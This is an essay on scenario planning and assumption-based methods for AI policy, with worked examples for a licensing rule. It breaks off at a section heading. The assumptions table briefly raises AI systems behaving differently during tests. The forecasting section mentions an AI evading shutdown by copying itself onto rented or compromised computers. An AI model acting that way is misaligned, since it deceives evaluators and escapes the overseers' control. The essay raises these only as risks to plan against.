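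Even the word "suppose" is ambiguous. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929 that people decide what follows from a supposition by adding it hypothetically to what they already know. They can do this in two ways, as a standard example about President Kennedy's assassination shows. Nearly everyone accepts "if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did", because they know that Kennedy was shot. Far fewer accept "if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have", because it suggests that a second assassin was ready to act. In the first sentence, the supposition is news about what happened, while in the second it is a change in what happened.

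An official who treats automated research as news should also reconsider her theories. Suppose she gives slow diffusion a 60% chance of being right and rapid diffusion 40%. She thinks that AI has a 10% chance of doing most AI research by 2028 if slow diffusion is right, and a 30% chance if rapid diffusion is right, because AI companies also have to reorganise their work around new tools. If she learned that it had happened, her probability for slow diffusion should fall to

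(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.06 / 0.18 ≈ 33%.

If she treats the supposition as a change imposed on the world, her probability stays at 60%. Two officials with identical beliefs could therefore write different scenarios because they understand "suppose" differently. For a future that could happen, the ministry should usually treat the supposition as news, because officials would learn something if it happened.

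### Shared premises and rival theories

The planner could try to use only claims that nearly everyone accepts. These are enough to show that the licensing rule doesn't cover systems that companies use only internally, since people who expect slow diffusion and people who expect rapid diffusion agree that a company can use a system without releasing it.

But weak premises usually lead to weak conclusions. The ministry can't tell from these premises whether a dangerous system is likely to fall into the gap, or whether closing it would justify sending inspectors into every developer's offices. An agreed premise can also lead to opposite results. Both scenarios above assume that companies want to make money, but in one this leads them to release their best systems and in the other to keep those systems for themselves. And an agreed premise can be false, as Shell's managers discovered when oil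 supply stopped keeping up with demand.

It is more useful to work through the supposition under several rival theories, as the example did with diffusion. Officials can then see which repairs depend on which theory, and they might find a measure that helps under each, such as a reporting duty.

The number of scenarios doubles with each two-sided dispute. With three disputes, each supposition has eight versions, so ten suppositions produce 80 scenarios. Computers can work through far more cases than people can, provided someone can write the theories as equations. But the scenarios cover only the theories that someone has thought of. If every theory on the list makes the same mistake about customers, all 80 scenarios will contain it. The ministry also still has to judge which theories might be right and should be included, though this is much easier than judging which theory is right.

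### Betz on possible futures

The planner could make an even weaker claim, that her scenario is consistent with present knowledge. The philosopher Gregor Betz has examined what such a claim requires, mainly for climate scenarios. He argues in *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises* (2009) that a climate simulation can show only what may be true of the climate. Governments then have to make policy from a range of possibilities, so how scientists decide what to include in that range matters a great deal.

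He contrasts "modal inductivism", which admits a scenario only if someone has shown that it is possible, with "modal falsificationism", which admits every scenario that nobody has shown to be impossible. For example, a school may have to fit 200 lessons into ten rooms. A finished timetable without clashes proves that this can be done, while a contradiction, such as a teacher who has to be in two rooms at once, proves that it can't. Until someone produces one or the other, the question is open, because failing to find a contradiction doesn't prove that a timetable is possible.

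Betz speaks of "verified" and "falsified" possibilities, terms that go back to *What's the worst case?*, his 2010 paper on possibilistic prediction. Verifying a possibility means showing that the scenario is consistent with what people know, not that it is true. Falsifying the possibility means showing that the scenario is false, given what people know.

Betz considers modal inductivism severely flawed and thinks the IPCC implicitly relied on it in its third assessment report. The rule leaves out any danger that scientists haven't yet demonstrated, which makes it a poor basis for cautious policy. In a blog post summarising Betz's argument, the climate scientist Judith Curry (2010) made a related complaint about a newer set of scenarios. She doubted that even a carbon dioxide concentration of 1,370 parts per million in 2100 was high enough to count as "barely feasible". That figure belongs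 to the pathway now called RCP8.5, which other researchers later criticised as unlikely. Both criticisms could be right, because a scenario can be improbable and still fall short of the limit of what is possible.

Modal falsificationism has the opposite weakness. It admits anything that nobody has refuted, including scenarios that nobody has tried to refute. Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, proposes to escape the dilemma by giving up the single label "possible" and stating more precisely what people know about each possibility. The ministry could apply his distinction like this:

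| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads a quarter of one company's AI research | Shown to be possible, if the company's figure is right | Anthropic reports that it has happened |
| AI does most AI research by the end of 2028 | Not refuted | No known fact excludes it, but nobody has shown that it fits everything people know |
| An AI on Mars answers people on Earth within a second | Refuted | The signal can't travel fast enough |

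It would be hard to move the claim about 2028 into the first category. *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (Katzav, 2023) explains that, for Betz, one way to show that a claim is possible is to derive it from known truths. A simulation built on simplifications doesn't do this, because some of its assumptions are known to be false. The simple growth model of AI research has the same defect, since it allows software to become infinitely good. The model can't show that a takeoff is consistent with what people know, but it can give them a reason to look into one. Betz suggests that in some fields simulations may be most useful for this sort of creative work.

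A further obstacle applies to claims about research: anyone who could describe in detail the methods AI will use to do most AI research in 2028 would already have those methods. Karl Popper argued on similar grounds that nobody can predict scientific progress.

Katzav thinks Betz's standard is stricter than the one climate scientists use. He counts a claim as possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with at least approximate knowledge of the circumstances and mechanisms involved. One of his examples is the hypothesis that Antarctica will add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100. The loss of floating ice shelves could expose tall ice cliffs, which might collapse and expose more cliffs behind them. In 2016 DeConto and Pollard used an ice-sheet model to argue that this could happen. According to Katzav, scientists often accept such a possibility without checking it against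 everything they know, as long as something like the real mechanism could bring it about.

This standard is easier to meet, and it makes the need for theory explicit. To show that takeoff is possible in Katzav's sense, an adviser needs approximate knowledge of how research effort turns into progress, which is what believers and sceptics disagree about.

Betz's standard also depends on theory, because someone has to decide what belongs in K. If K contains only physics and well-documented facts, it rules out hardly any AI scenarios, leaving the ministry with far too many. If K also contains the claim that firms need decades to reorganise around a new technology, it rules out the rapid scenario, but believers in rapid diffusion will deny that anyone knows this. Betz accepts that background knowledge consists of fallible claims. He also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that where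 people draw the line between possible and impossible can matter as much as their rule for making decisions. In the ministry's regret table, for example, removing one future changed the winning policy.

In *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists*, the philosopher of science John Norton defines the possible as what the evidence positively allows, so a lack of contrary evidence is not enough to show that something is possible. On this view, an official who knows of nothing that would prevent a takeoff has not shown that one is possible. Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, extends Norton's work by treating what is possible given the evidence, given a hypothesis, or contrary to fact as cases of one conditional notion. The planner's "suppose" fits this account well, because what it makes possible depends on what else she holds fixed. Gyenis takes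 his examples from physics, where people can usually state precisely what they are holding fixed, which AI planners can seldom do.

### How much to spend on a supposition

An official can accept "if AI does most AI research by 2028, we will need 200 more inspectors" without spending anything, but hiring the inspectors costs money. Suppose that training them costs £20 million and would prevent £2 billion of harm if AI does most AI research by 2028, and none otherwise. The training is then worth its cost if the chance of that happening is more than 1%. Officials who put the chance at 5% and 30% can agree to pay for it, but both have judged that the chance exceeds 1%.

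The £2 billion figure also depends on a theory of how AI spreads. If AI spreads slowly and a flawed system reaches few firms, the inspectors might prevent only £100 million of harm, and the required probability would rise to 20%. Justifying a precaution therefore takes more theory when its cost is high relative to the losses it might prevent.

Some defenders of possibilism accept that possibility alone isn't enough. For any outcome that scientists judge possible, *A possibilistic epistemology of climate modeling* also considers how remote the possibility is. Betz takes a bolder approach in *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?*, arguing that if scientists can't find a firm upper limit for future warming, governments should cut emissions more drastically.

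Nobody has found a firm upper limit for the speed of AI progress either, but this does not settle whether a ministry should halt AI research. Nobody has ruled out that a halt would itself lead to disaster, for example by letting a government that ignores the halt take the lead. Betz's argument is stronger for the climate because cutting emissions reduces warming whatever the upper limit turns out to be. With AI, advisers disagree about which policies would reduce the danger at all.

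The ministry can still use probabilities for other questions even if it lacks good ones for takeoff. *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models* argues that the usual objections to probabilities justify, at most, deciding case by case whether to use them. Officials could give probabilities for next year's chip deliveries, since they have records of past ones, and describe takeoff as a possibility that nobody has refuted.

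### What a planner can do without

People who claim that scenarios don't depend on theory may mean only that scenarios don't need a single theory. The licensing example supports this weaker claim, because the ministry used two incompatible theories of diffusion and learned something about its rule from each.

They may instead mean that planners don't have to believe the theories they use. This is also right, because an official who thinks rapid diffusion won't happen can still work out what it would imply for inspectors. But to justify spending money on the basis of that theory, she has to think it has some chance of being right. In the example with the inspectors, a 1% chance was enough.

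The arguments don't support the strongest claim, that scenarios need no theory at all. Anyone can write "AI does most AI research in 2028" without a theory, but to work out what this would do to a ministry's licensing rule, officials need general claims that connect automated research to what companies and customers do. Choosing scenarios by their stakes, using shared premises and claiming only that a scenario is consistent each reduce how much the planner has to assume, but none of them removes the need for such claims.

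A defender of the proposal could fairly complain that this conclusion depends on a very broad definition of "theory", one that includes the observation that companies use their own products. For some purposes the planner needs only such observations. She can notice that a licence required at release doesn't cover internal use without choosing between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. But she needs more contentious claims to judge how much that gap matters.

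### When suppositions turn into expectations

Officials who work with the same supposition for months may start to expect it to come true. Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) describes a similar slide in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. A speaker begins with a technology that is at best possible, then names a consequence that demands immediate attention, and by the end of the sentence the technology seems inevitable. One of his examples is the proposal to make machines responsible under criminal law, in case machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency. Lawyers could work on this for years without asking whether machines will acquire that kind of agency.

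Nordmann contrasts such statements with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current warming trends continue. People respond by asking whether the trends will continue and whether anyone can stop them, so the warning directs attention back to the present. The ministry could treat its supposition the same way by asking what would have to happen in 2027 for AI to do most AI research in 2028, and whether the government could influence it.

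Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce and that people shouldn't waste it on incredible futures. Officials' time is scarce too, but a law can take years to pass, and the 1% threshold for training inspectors shows that even an improbable future can deserve some of that time. Nordmann's evidence consists of texts, such as a newspaper article that called predictions of brain implants anything but far-fetched because scientists were debating them. These texts show writers sliding from "if" to "then", but they don't show how often this changes readers' expectations.

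The history of RCP8.5 is better evidence, because many people came to treat that exploratory scenario as the expected future. Something similar may be happening with investment in AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that technology firms may be spending enormous sums because falling behind a rival that reached AGI first would be catastrophic, whether or not they have concluded that AGI is near. If so, they are acting on a supposition, but observers can mistake the spending for a forecast, and the firms' forecasts and investments can reinforce each other.

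A widely shared expectation can even help make itself true. Nordmann gives the example of Moore's Law, which the computer industry used as a roadmap. An expectation that AI will soon do most AI research could likewise attract the money and engineers needed to make that happen.

The ministry could test whether its own exercises have this effect by randomly assigning officials to work on either automated research or stalled progress. It would ask everyone to estimate the probability of both futures before the first session and after the fifth. If each group's estimate rose mainly for the future it had worked on, though neither group had received new evidence, the exercises would be changing what officials expect.

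## Finding assumptions and checking them against events

Even if the ministry can't avoid making assumptions, it can find out which ones its licensing rule depends on and watch whether they hold. RAND developed a method for this while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating from trends. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) consider this reasonable for the stable years of the Cold War. After the Soviet empire collapsed, no single future was very likely, so they proposed starting from the Army's existing plans and asking what would have to be true for those plans to work.

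### Assumption-based planning

The ministry begins by listing its plan's assumptions, the claims about the future that the plan relies on. Plans rarely state them all. To find the rest, officials can ask what kind of world would make each choice in the plan the right one. Requiring inspections before release, for example, makes sense if developers release their best systems. RAND examined an Army document this way and found 23 assumptions, only 15 of which were stated. Dewar and colleagues later reviewed nine of the 23 and judged that only the unstated ones were arguably important.

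The next step is to identify the assumptions that the plan depends on and that could turn out to be false. In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success depends heavily on it. One way to judge this is by how much the ministry would have to change its rule if the assumption were false. For example, if the ministry wrongly assumes that most licensed systems will be chatbots, inspectors will need different tests, but the law can stay as it is.

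An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the planning period. This method therefore also depends on judgments of plausibility, so an official who considers takeoff implausible will find fewer vulnerable assumptions in the rule. Dewar illustrates the danger with American officers in 1940 who dismiss, without consideration, a possible Japanese attack on a naval base in Hawaii.

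RAND used a thought experiment to try to make people rely less on present trends when imagining the future. It asked 16 of its analysts and visiting Army officers to imagine waking after a 30-year sleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, and then had to work out what the Army now did. Someone who asks whether the United Nations has a capable army has thought of one way the US could lose its role as the world's policeman. The ministry could likewise ask its advisers what they would want to know if they woke in 2036 and had to decide whether to keep the licensing rule.

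Dewar and colleagues took the experts' concern about a change as a sign that it was plausible. This is a sensible way to avoid missing dangers, but everyone in the group worked at RAND, so a change that worried nobody there would have been left off the list.

The other three steps can come in any order. Officials choose signposts, which are observable events that show an assumption is failing. They take shaping actions to protect the assumption and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example, someone has a dinner date and an unreliable car. Getting the car repaired is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour in advance to lend one is a hedging action.

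The table applies the method to the licensing rule, again with an authority that can inspect four systems a month. The thresholds are invented.

| Assumption | What could break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers release their best systems | Private use earns more than sales | A developer uses a system for six months without applying for a licence | Promise a decision within a month | Draft a law allowing inspections inside companies |
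| Inspectors can keep up | Applications rise to ten a month | More than 12 systems are waiting, which is three months' work | Charge fees that pay for more inspectors | Agree to accept allied countries' inspections |
| Few companies can build dangerous systems | New methods make training much cheaper | A free model matches the best licensed model of the previous year | Help developers protect their methods from theft | Train an emergency response team |
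| Tests reveal dangerous abilities | Systems behave differently during tests | A licensed system does something dangerous that it never did in tests | Pay for research on better tests | Plan how hospitals and banks would cope if a system lost its licence |

The first signpost in the table gives the ministry another reason to add a reporting duty, because the ministry can't observe it unless companies disclose what they use internally.

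Hedging actions usually take more thought than shaping actions, because officials have to imagine that the assumption has already failed. RAND wrote a fictional world around each failure it examined. Building scenarios this way guarantees that each one is relevant to the plan. A ministry that uses published scenarios may find that none of them tests the weakest part of its rule.

### Clear and misleading signposts

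Dewar and colleagues found it hard to choose clear signposts. In one of their imagined worlds, the United Nations replaces the US as the main international peacekeeper. A single UN intervention could be an exception, and they thought even seven in a row would leave room for doubt. They advised planners to collect evidence on both sides and decide how much would be enough.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise any scenario with a long timeline once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. An outside evaluator can test this directly. Their other trigger, that AI does more than half of AI research, is less clear, because one company might count experiments and another decisions. Companies could also exaggerate the share to impress investors, or understate it to avoid attention, for example if a ministry announced that inspections would begin at 50%.

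Shell had better luck with people as signposts. In the 1980s it was considering a very expensive North Sea gas platform that would pay off only if gas prices held up. Western Europe informally limited Soviet gas and oil to 35% of its markets, and Shell's planners worried that a friendlier Soviet Union would end the limit and bring prices down. They wrote a scenario called "The Greening of Russia" and listed people who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. Dewar and colleagues take the story from a book by Peter Schwartz, who gives no details of how Shell responded. The story therefore shows that a signpost can work, but not how much Shell gained from it.

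Finding an assumption doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it in time. In late 2000, RAND pointed out to a manufacturer's head of planning that his plans seemed to assume an endless boom. He was taken aback and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully considered one. Dewar admits it is difficult to count the surprises the method has prevented.

### Asking opponents what would change their minds

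Advisers can agree on a signpost and still disagree about what it would show. Sarma and colleagues want to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values. *Why They Disagree* similarly sorts the premises of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Observing events can resolve a dispute about how many firms use a system, but not one about how much danger a government should accept for the sake of growth.

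Where the dispute is about facts or causes, each side can give conditional forecasts, which are the probabilities it would assign if it learned a particular fact. Suppose a believer and a sceptic are estimating the chance of a takeoff by 2035. They ask how their estimates would change if AI could complete research projects lasting several weeks by the end of 2027. The believer gives AI a 60% chance of reaching that point by then, and the sceptic gives it 20%. These figures are also invented.

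| | Believer's chance of takeoff | Sceptic's chance of takeoff | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40% | 5% | 35 |
| If AI can do it | 55% | 17% | 38 |
| If it can't | 17.5% | 2% | 15.5 |

Each adviser's conditional forecasts must average out to the present one. For the believer,

0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 17.5% = 40%.

The believer expects the gap to be 0.6 × 38 + 0.4 × 15.5 = 29 points once they know the answer. The same calculation with the sceptic's probabilities gives 20 points. Both expect the gap to narrow because each expects the other to move closer. If they gave the finding the same probability, the expected gap would stay at 35 points, as long as the believer's figure stayed higher whatever the answer. To narrow the gap, they therefore need a question on which they expect different answers, and the answer has to affect at least one person's figure.

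### The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute used this approach in an adversarial collaboration. Opposing scientists design decisive tests together in this method, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues explain in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions that events would answer by 2030. The best questions were those whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

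The median worried participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Part of this small change came from events outside the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could operate by itself outside a laboratory and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The question was also ambiguous, so participants could have been forecasting different events. Some might have counted a system that avoided a shutdown by renting computers from several companies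 and copying itself onto them, while others might have required it to break into secure data centres, which would be much harder.

The groups still disagreed after the median sceptic had put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, even though each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Most of their disagreement was about what would happen after 2030, and much of it went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinctions that followed when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

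These are theories in the broad sense, and little that happens before 2030 would overturn either. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. It may have been informative because people follow their friends, or because they would reasonably take a friend's change of mind as a sign of new evidence.

The two groups were closer on other questions. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, and the median worried participant gave 40%. One participant thought a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Before spending eight weeks trying to reconcile opposing advisers' probabilities, the ministry should therefore ask them which policies they would choose.

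The experiment had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how often such debates fail. Its funder, Open Philanthropy, also helped find the worried participants. But poor questions weren't the only reason most of the disagreement remained. In a related study, the institute interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters to produce 75 questions about AI. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative each answer would be about the risk of human extinction. The questions due to resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

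If its advisers still disagree, the ministry can keep both theories in its scenario set. It can also record now what each adviser expects to see by 2030, so that nobody can later claim to have expected whatever happened.

### Whose picture of the future counts as normal

Researchers who take a critical approach to the future ask how some pictures of it came to seem normal, who promotes them, and whom they leave out. Urueña López favours this scrutiny and wants a wide range of people to help judge which futures are plausible and which are desirable. For instance, a union might ask why all the scenarios treat the pace of automation as something that happens to workers, when employers choose it.

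Oldenburg and Papyshev look for such pictures in AI policy. A 2023 American executive order used 10²⁶ operations of training computation as a trigger for regulation. They object that this equates computing power with danger. Better software could also make the threshold fail. If developers keep finding better methods at the average rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for 2019 to 2026, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched two years later with less than a sixth of that. Officials might still have a good reason to use the threshold, since computing power is much easier to measure than danger, but they would then need a signpost for when to lower it.

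The two researchers also criticise the EU's AI Act for sorting systems into risk categories in advance, as if the risks would stay the same wherever people used them. They recommend continuous monitoring instead, which is close to what RAND proposed for the Army. They concede that their study doesn't show how ideas about AI's future reach policymakers, so although it can show that a law fits a certain picture of the future, it can't show that the picture produced the law.

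One objection is that wider participation adds views without testing them. If the ministry invites 100 nurses, artists and trade unionists to discuss takeoff, it will hear more opinions, but it won't learn whether AI can speed up AI research. The members of a larger group can also all make the same mistake.

The best reply is that officials can't test an assumption until someone has noticed it. Dewar, who was not a critical theorist, recommends showing outsiders a list headed "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", because newcomers often spot what the planners took for granted. Some participants also bring evidence; a nurse, for example, may know that her ward bought an AI system and stopped using it. Others can say which outcomes they would accept, which the ministry couldn't learn from an experiment.

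The reply justifies inviting more people to list assumptions and discuss aims, but not treating their agreement as evidence about what AI will be able to do.

### What an outcome can refute

Scenario writers who called a takeoff by 2030 plausible claimed only that it could happen, so they weren't necessarily wrong if 2030 arrives without one. Even a planner who wrote ten unrelated scenarios and correctly gave each a 10% chance would see none of them come true about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

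Events can, however, show that a scenario set was wrong to exclude a future. The Centre for Future Generations excluded futures in which the US and China enter an escalating AI race even though AI can't greatly speed up AI research. If one of those futures occurred, the exclusion would be wrong, because whatever happens must have been possible. This is a reason for critics of a scenario set to look first at what it excluded.

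Planners can also test whether a set of scenarios covers a wide enough range if they say in advance how often they expect events to stay inside it. Suppose they give each of six factors a 90% chance of ending up between the two extremes they chose. If the factors are independent, there is about a 47% chance that at least one will fall outside, so a single miss proves little. The chance of three or more misses is less than 2%, so that many would suggest the planners had drawn the range too narrowly. Real factors influence one another, so several misses could have a single cause and would be somewhat weaker evidence.

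Conditional claims are easier to check in parts. A scenario might include the claim that rapid adoption will lead to a backlog of inspections. If adoption is rapid but no backlog appears, something in the reasoning was wrong. If adoption is slow, the claim remains untested.

### How the British scenarios changed

The two British editions can be checked in this way. The Government Office for Science revised its first set because AI had changed so much. Between March 2024 and February 2026, the length of software task that leading systems could complete with about a 50% success rate rose from around four minutes to 12 hours. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that had cost far less to train than its Western competitors. The office thinks this release ended America's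 uncontested lead.

In its first set of claims, the office treated it as settled that the best models would keep improving for the next few years, and they did. The office also reviewed its critical uncertainties and decided they still covered the main unknowns, then rewrote all the evidence behind them.

Keeping the same factors is reasonable, but it is weak evidence that the first set was right, since capability, security and adoption would probably have remained uncertain whatever happened. The change in the slowest scenario is more informative. "AI Disappoints" in 2023 and "Slow Burn" in 2026 both score 1 out of 5 for capability, but on different scales, and in Slow Burn AI writes nearly all computer code. The office's idea of slow progress had therefore changed more than the scores alone show.

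If the office redefines the bottom of the scale in every edition, it can always include a slow scenario and never find out that it was wrong about slow progress. To prevent this, it could attach fixed measurements to each score, such as the length of task a system can complete, and report them again in the next edition. It could also say which outcomes would count against a scenario. The office expects the real future to contain elements of all five, so almost any outcome will partly resemble each of them.

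### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it gives dates and quantities. The AI Futures Project compared its scenario with events and estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as it had forecast. Its estimates during 2026 were higher.

Graders score pace by dividing the progress that occurred by the progress the forecasters expected over the same period. If the forecasters expected a test score to rise from 40 to 80 in a year and it reached 66, it rose 26 points instead of 40, or 65% of the forecast pace. An average over several measures can hide large differences, since one measure at 100% and another at 30% also average 65%. The average also depends on which measures the graders include and how they weight them.

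If progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, an event placed 24 months after the scenario's start would arrive after about 37 months. In *AI 2027*, however, progress accelerates as AI speeds up AI research, so a delay before the speed-up is weak evidence of how fast progress will be afterwards, or of whether the speed-up will come at all. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for rapid gains in capability, so a score of 65% for 2025 doesn't favour either theory by much.

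A scenario could score perfectly and still be wrong about the mechanism. For example, it might predict that AI training will become 12 times as effective in two years because companies use three times as much computing power and AI systems discover methods that are four times as good. If companies instead buy six times as much computing power and the methods become only twice as good, the total is still 12 and the prediction comes true on time. But progress from buying chips may stop when the money runs out, while progress from automated research might continue. The ministry would also have been watching the companies' research departments instead of their data centres, where most of the gain occurred.

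A scenario can also get the causes right and the date wrong. Wack's team at Shell expected the oil shock in 1975 and it came in 1973, but the team was right about why producers would limit supply. A grader who looked only at dates would mark the scenario down, although a manager who had believed it would have been better prepared than one who hadn't. Graders should therefore score a scenario's steps separately from its dates. They should also be independent of the people who wrote it. Sarma and colleagues similarly want independent researchers to compare the predictions of influential models for forecasting AI progress with outcomes as evidence accumulates.

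### Scenarios that change what people do

A scenario is harder to grade if people act on it. Suppose the ministry reads that its inspectors will miss systems that companies use internally. It extends the licensing rule, and no accident follows. The scenario may look wrong because the extended rule prevented the accident, or the accident may never have been likely. The three worried participants who lowered their estimates after policymakers began paying attention had allowed for a similar effect, since they expected a warning to reduce the danger.

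A scenario can also help bring about what it describes. Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise research by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the US, France and Germany all present AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such promises lock governments in, because the money they invest has to earn a return. This may well happen, but documents alone can't show how much governments would have spent anyway.

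The size of the effect depends on who reads the scenario. Soviet officials were unlikely to change policy because of a confidential document at Shell. But the people who run AI companies and write AI policy can read the published AI scenarios, and some of them can do a lot to make a scenario come true or prevent it.

The British set has a related problem. Its scenarios leave out the government's own actions, yet the government wants its departments to act on them. If departments do, the world of 2030 will differ from all five scenarios partly because the scenarios prompted those actions. Grading them fairly would require estimating what would have happened if the government had done nothing.

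Forecasters can make this easier by giving two probabilities before the decision, one for an accident if the ministry extends its rule and one for an accident if it doesn't. Only one of them can be checked against events, but people will be less likely to mistake a successful precaution for a false alarm. The ministry could also leave some forecasts sealed with an auditor until their dates have passed. This would keep the forecasts from influencing events, but nobody could use them as warnings.

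## Testing policies across many assumptions by computation

Ten suppositions, each worked through under every combination of positions in three two-sided disputes, give the ministry 80 scenarios, more than its officials could think through. A computer could run 80,000 if someone turned the suppositions and disputes into a model. In the early 1990s, researchers at RAND began looking for ways to run large numbers of scenarios without mistaking the results for forecasts.

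### Models that explore

The computer scientist Steven Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, asked why some large computer models succeed and others don't. He thought programs that simulate wind tunnels or nuclear explosions have worked very well because engineers could check their predictions by experiment. A combat model of a third world war can't be checked this way.

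Analysts often try to make up for this by adding detail. Bankes tells a fictional story about a military simulation with several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs. The detail makes the model look realistic and impresses its sponsors, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe the model. Setup takes so long that analysts can run only a few cases, and someone then discovers that a small change in one input can greatly change the outcome. The project eventually collapses, and work begins on a successor.

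Bankes proposed exploratory modelling instead. Analysts run many cases, often on several simple models, and treat each run as an experiment that shows what a set of assumptions implies. The result is a conditional, like the planner's "if AI does most AI research by 2028", except that a computer calculates the consequence. This is useful when effects feed back on one another, because even simple models can then produce results their builders did not expect. Bankes called the computer a "prosthesis for the imagination". He wanted a study to end in an argument that people could inspect. For example, an analyst might show that a policy does better than its rival even under assumptions chosen to favour the rival.

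### Robust decision making

Bankes's RAND colleagues Lempert and Popper had similar problems. They recall that one of them was working on climate change and the other on the move of formerly communist countries to market economies. The three developed robust decision making, in which people propose a strategy and use a computer to look for futures in which it would fail. They applied it to sustainable development in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Lempert (2025) argued in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that seeking predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, for problems like climate change.

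To use the method, the ministry would state its aims, list its policies and build a model that connects the two. It would then run each policy thousands of times over wide ranges of inputs and search the failures for conditions they have in common. Analysts call this last step "scenario discovery".

Suppose the ministry tests its licensing rule against 1,000 combinations of six inputs, including the share of AI research that machines do and the number of years firms take to adopt new systems. The rule counts as failing if a dangerous system operates for six months without an inspection, and it fails in 200 runs. The search finds 180 runs in which machines do more than 60% of AI research and firms take more than eight years to adopt new systems, and the rule fails in 150 of those. All these figures are invented.

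Two measures describe how well this region captures the failures. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it:

150 / 200 = 75%.

Density is the share of runs inside it that are failures:

150 / 180 ≈ 83%.

Outside the region, the rule fails in only 50 of 820 runs, or about 6%.

Improving one measure usually makes the other worse. If analysts loosen the conditions until the region holds 400 runs, 190 of them failures, coverage rises to 95% but density falls to 47.5%. If they tighten the conditions until only 40 runs remain, all of them failures, density is 100% but coverage is 20%. A common search program, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the runs and repeatedly cuts a thin slice from the end of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal raises density most. Analysts then decide where to stop. They also try to use few conditions, because officials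 can picture a world defined by two conditions much more easily than one defined by nine.

The region then becomes a scenario in which AI transforms research laboratories while most firms barely use it. This scenario was included because the licensing rule fails there, so nobody had to vote for it or think it likely. It is missing from the British government's 2026 set, where the more capable AI systems always come with high adoption.

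Advisers don't need to assign probabilities until after the search. Suppose that extending the rule to systems used inside companies would gain 8 points inside the region and lose 2 points everywhere else. As with the training of inspectors, advisers then only have to agree on whether the real future is more than 20% likely to fall inside the region. The ministry can also look for a better policy, such as starting with a reporting duty and adding inspections only if the reports show that machines do more than half of the research.

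Analysts still have to decide what counts as robust, and different definitions can favour different policies. Under a common definition, the most robust policy is the one whose regret stays below some limit in the most futures. Suppose one policy stays below the limit in 950 of 1,000 simulated futures but ends in catastrophe in the other 50, while a second policy exceeds the limit in 300, but only slightly. This definition favours the first policy, whereas choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret would favour the second. A ministry worried about rare disasters should therefore look at the worst futures as well as counting the good ones.

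### Energy and water

In an early application of the method, Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should reduce greenhouse gas emissions with a carbon tax alone or also subsidise low-emission technology. They built a model in which simulated producers choose between energy technologies and learn about them from their own experience and from one another. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, such as how the costs of each technology would change.

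The researchers kept only versions of the model that reproduced economic growth and the market shares of different energy sources from 1950 to 2000. A search program then selected 1,611 versions that differed from one another as much as possible. Although all of them matched the same 50 years of history, their projections of emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten. The researchers compared four policies: a tax, a subsidy, both, and neither. Combining the tax and subsidy was the most robust policy, whether they looked for low regret across many futures or for the smallest maximum regret.

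Water planners have used the method too. Lempert (2016) describes a study in which the US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal water agency, worked with seven states to assess supply and demand on the Colorado River over the next 50 years. Analysts calculated the best package of measures for each of many futures, then looked for measures that appeared in most packages. A plan could start with those and add others depending on which future came about. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) traces the bureau's interest in such techniques to this 2012 study and cites a drought of unexpected length and severity as evidence that planners need them.

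### A proposal for AI policy

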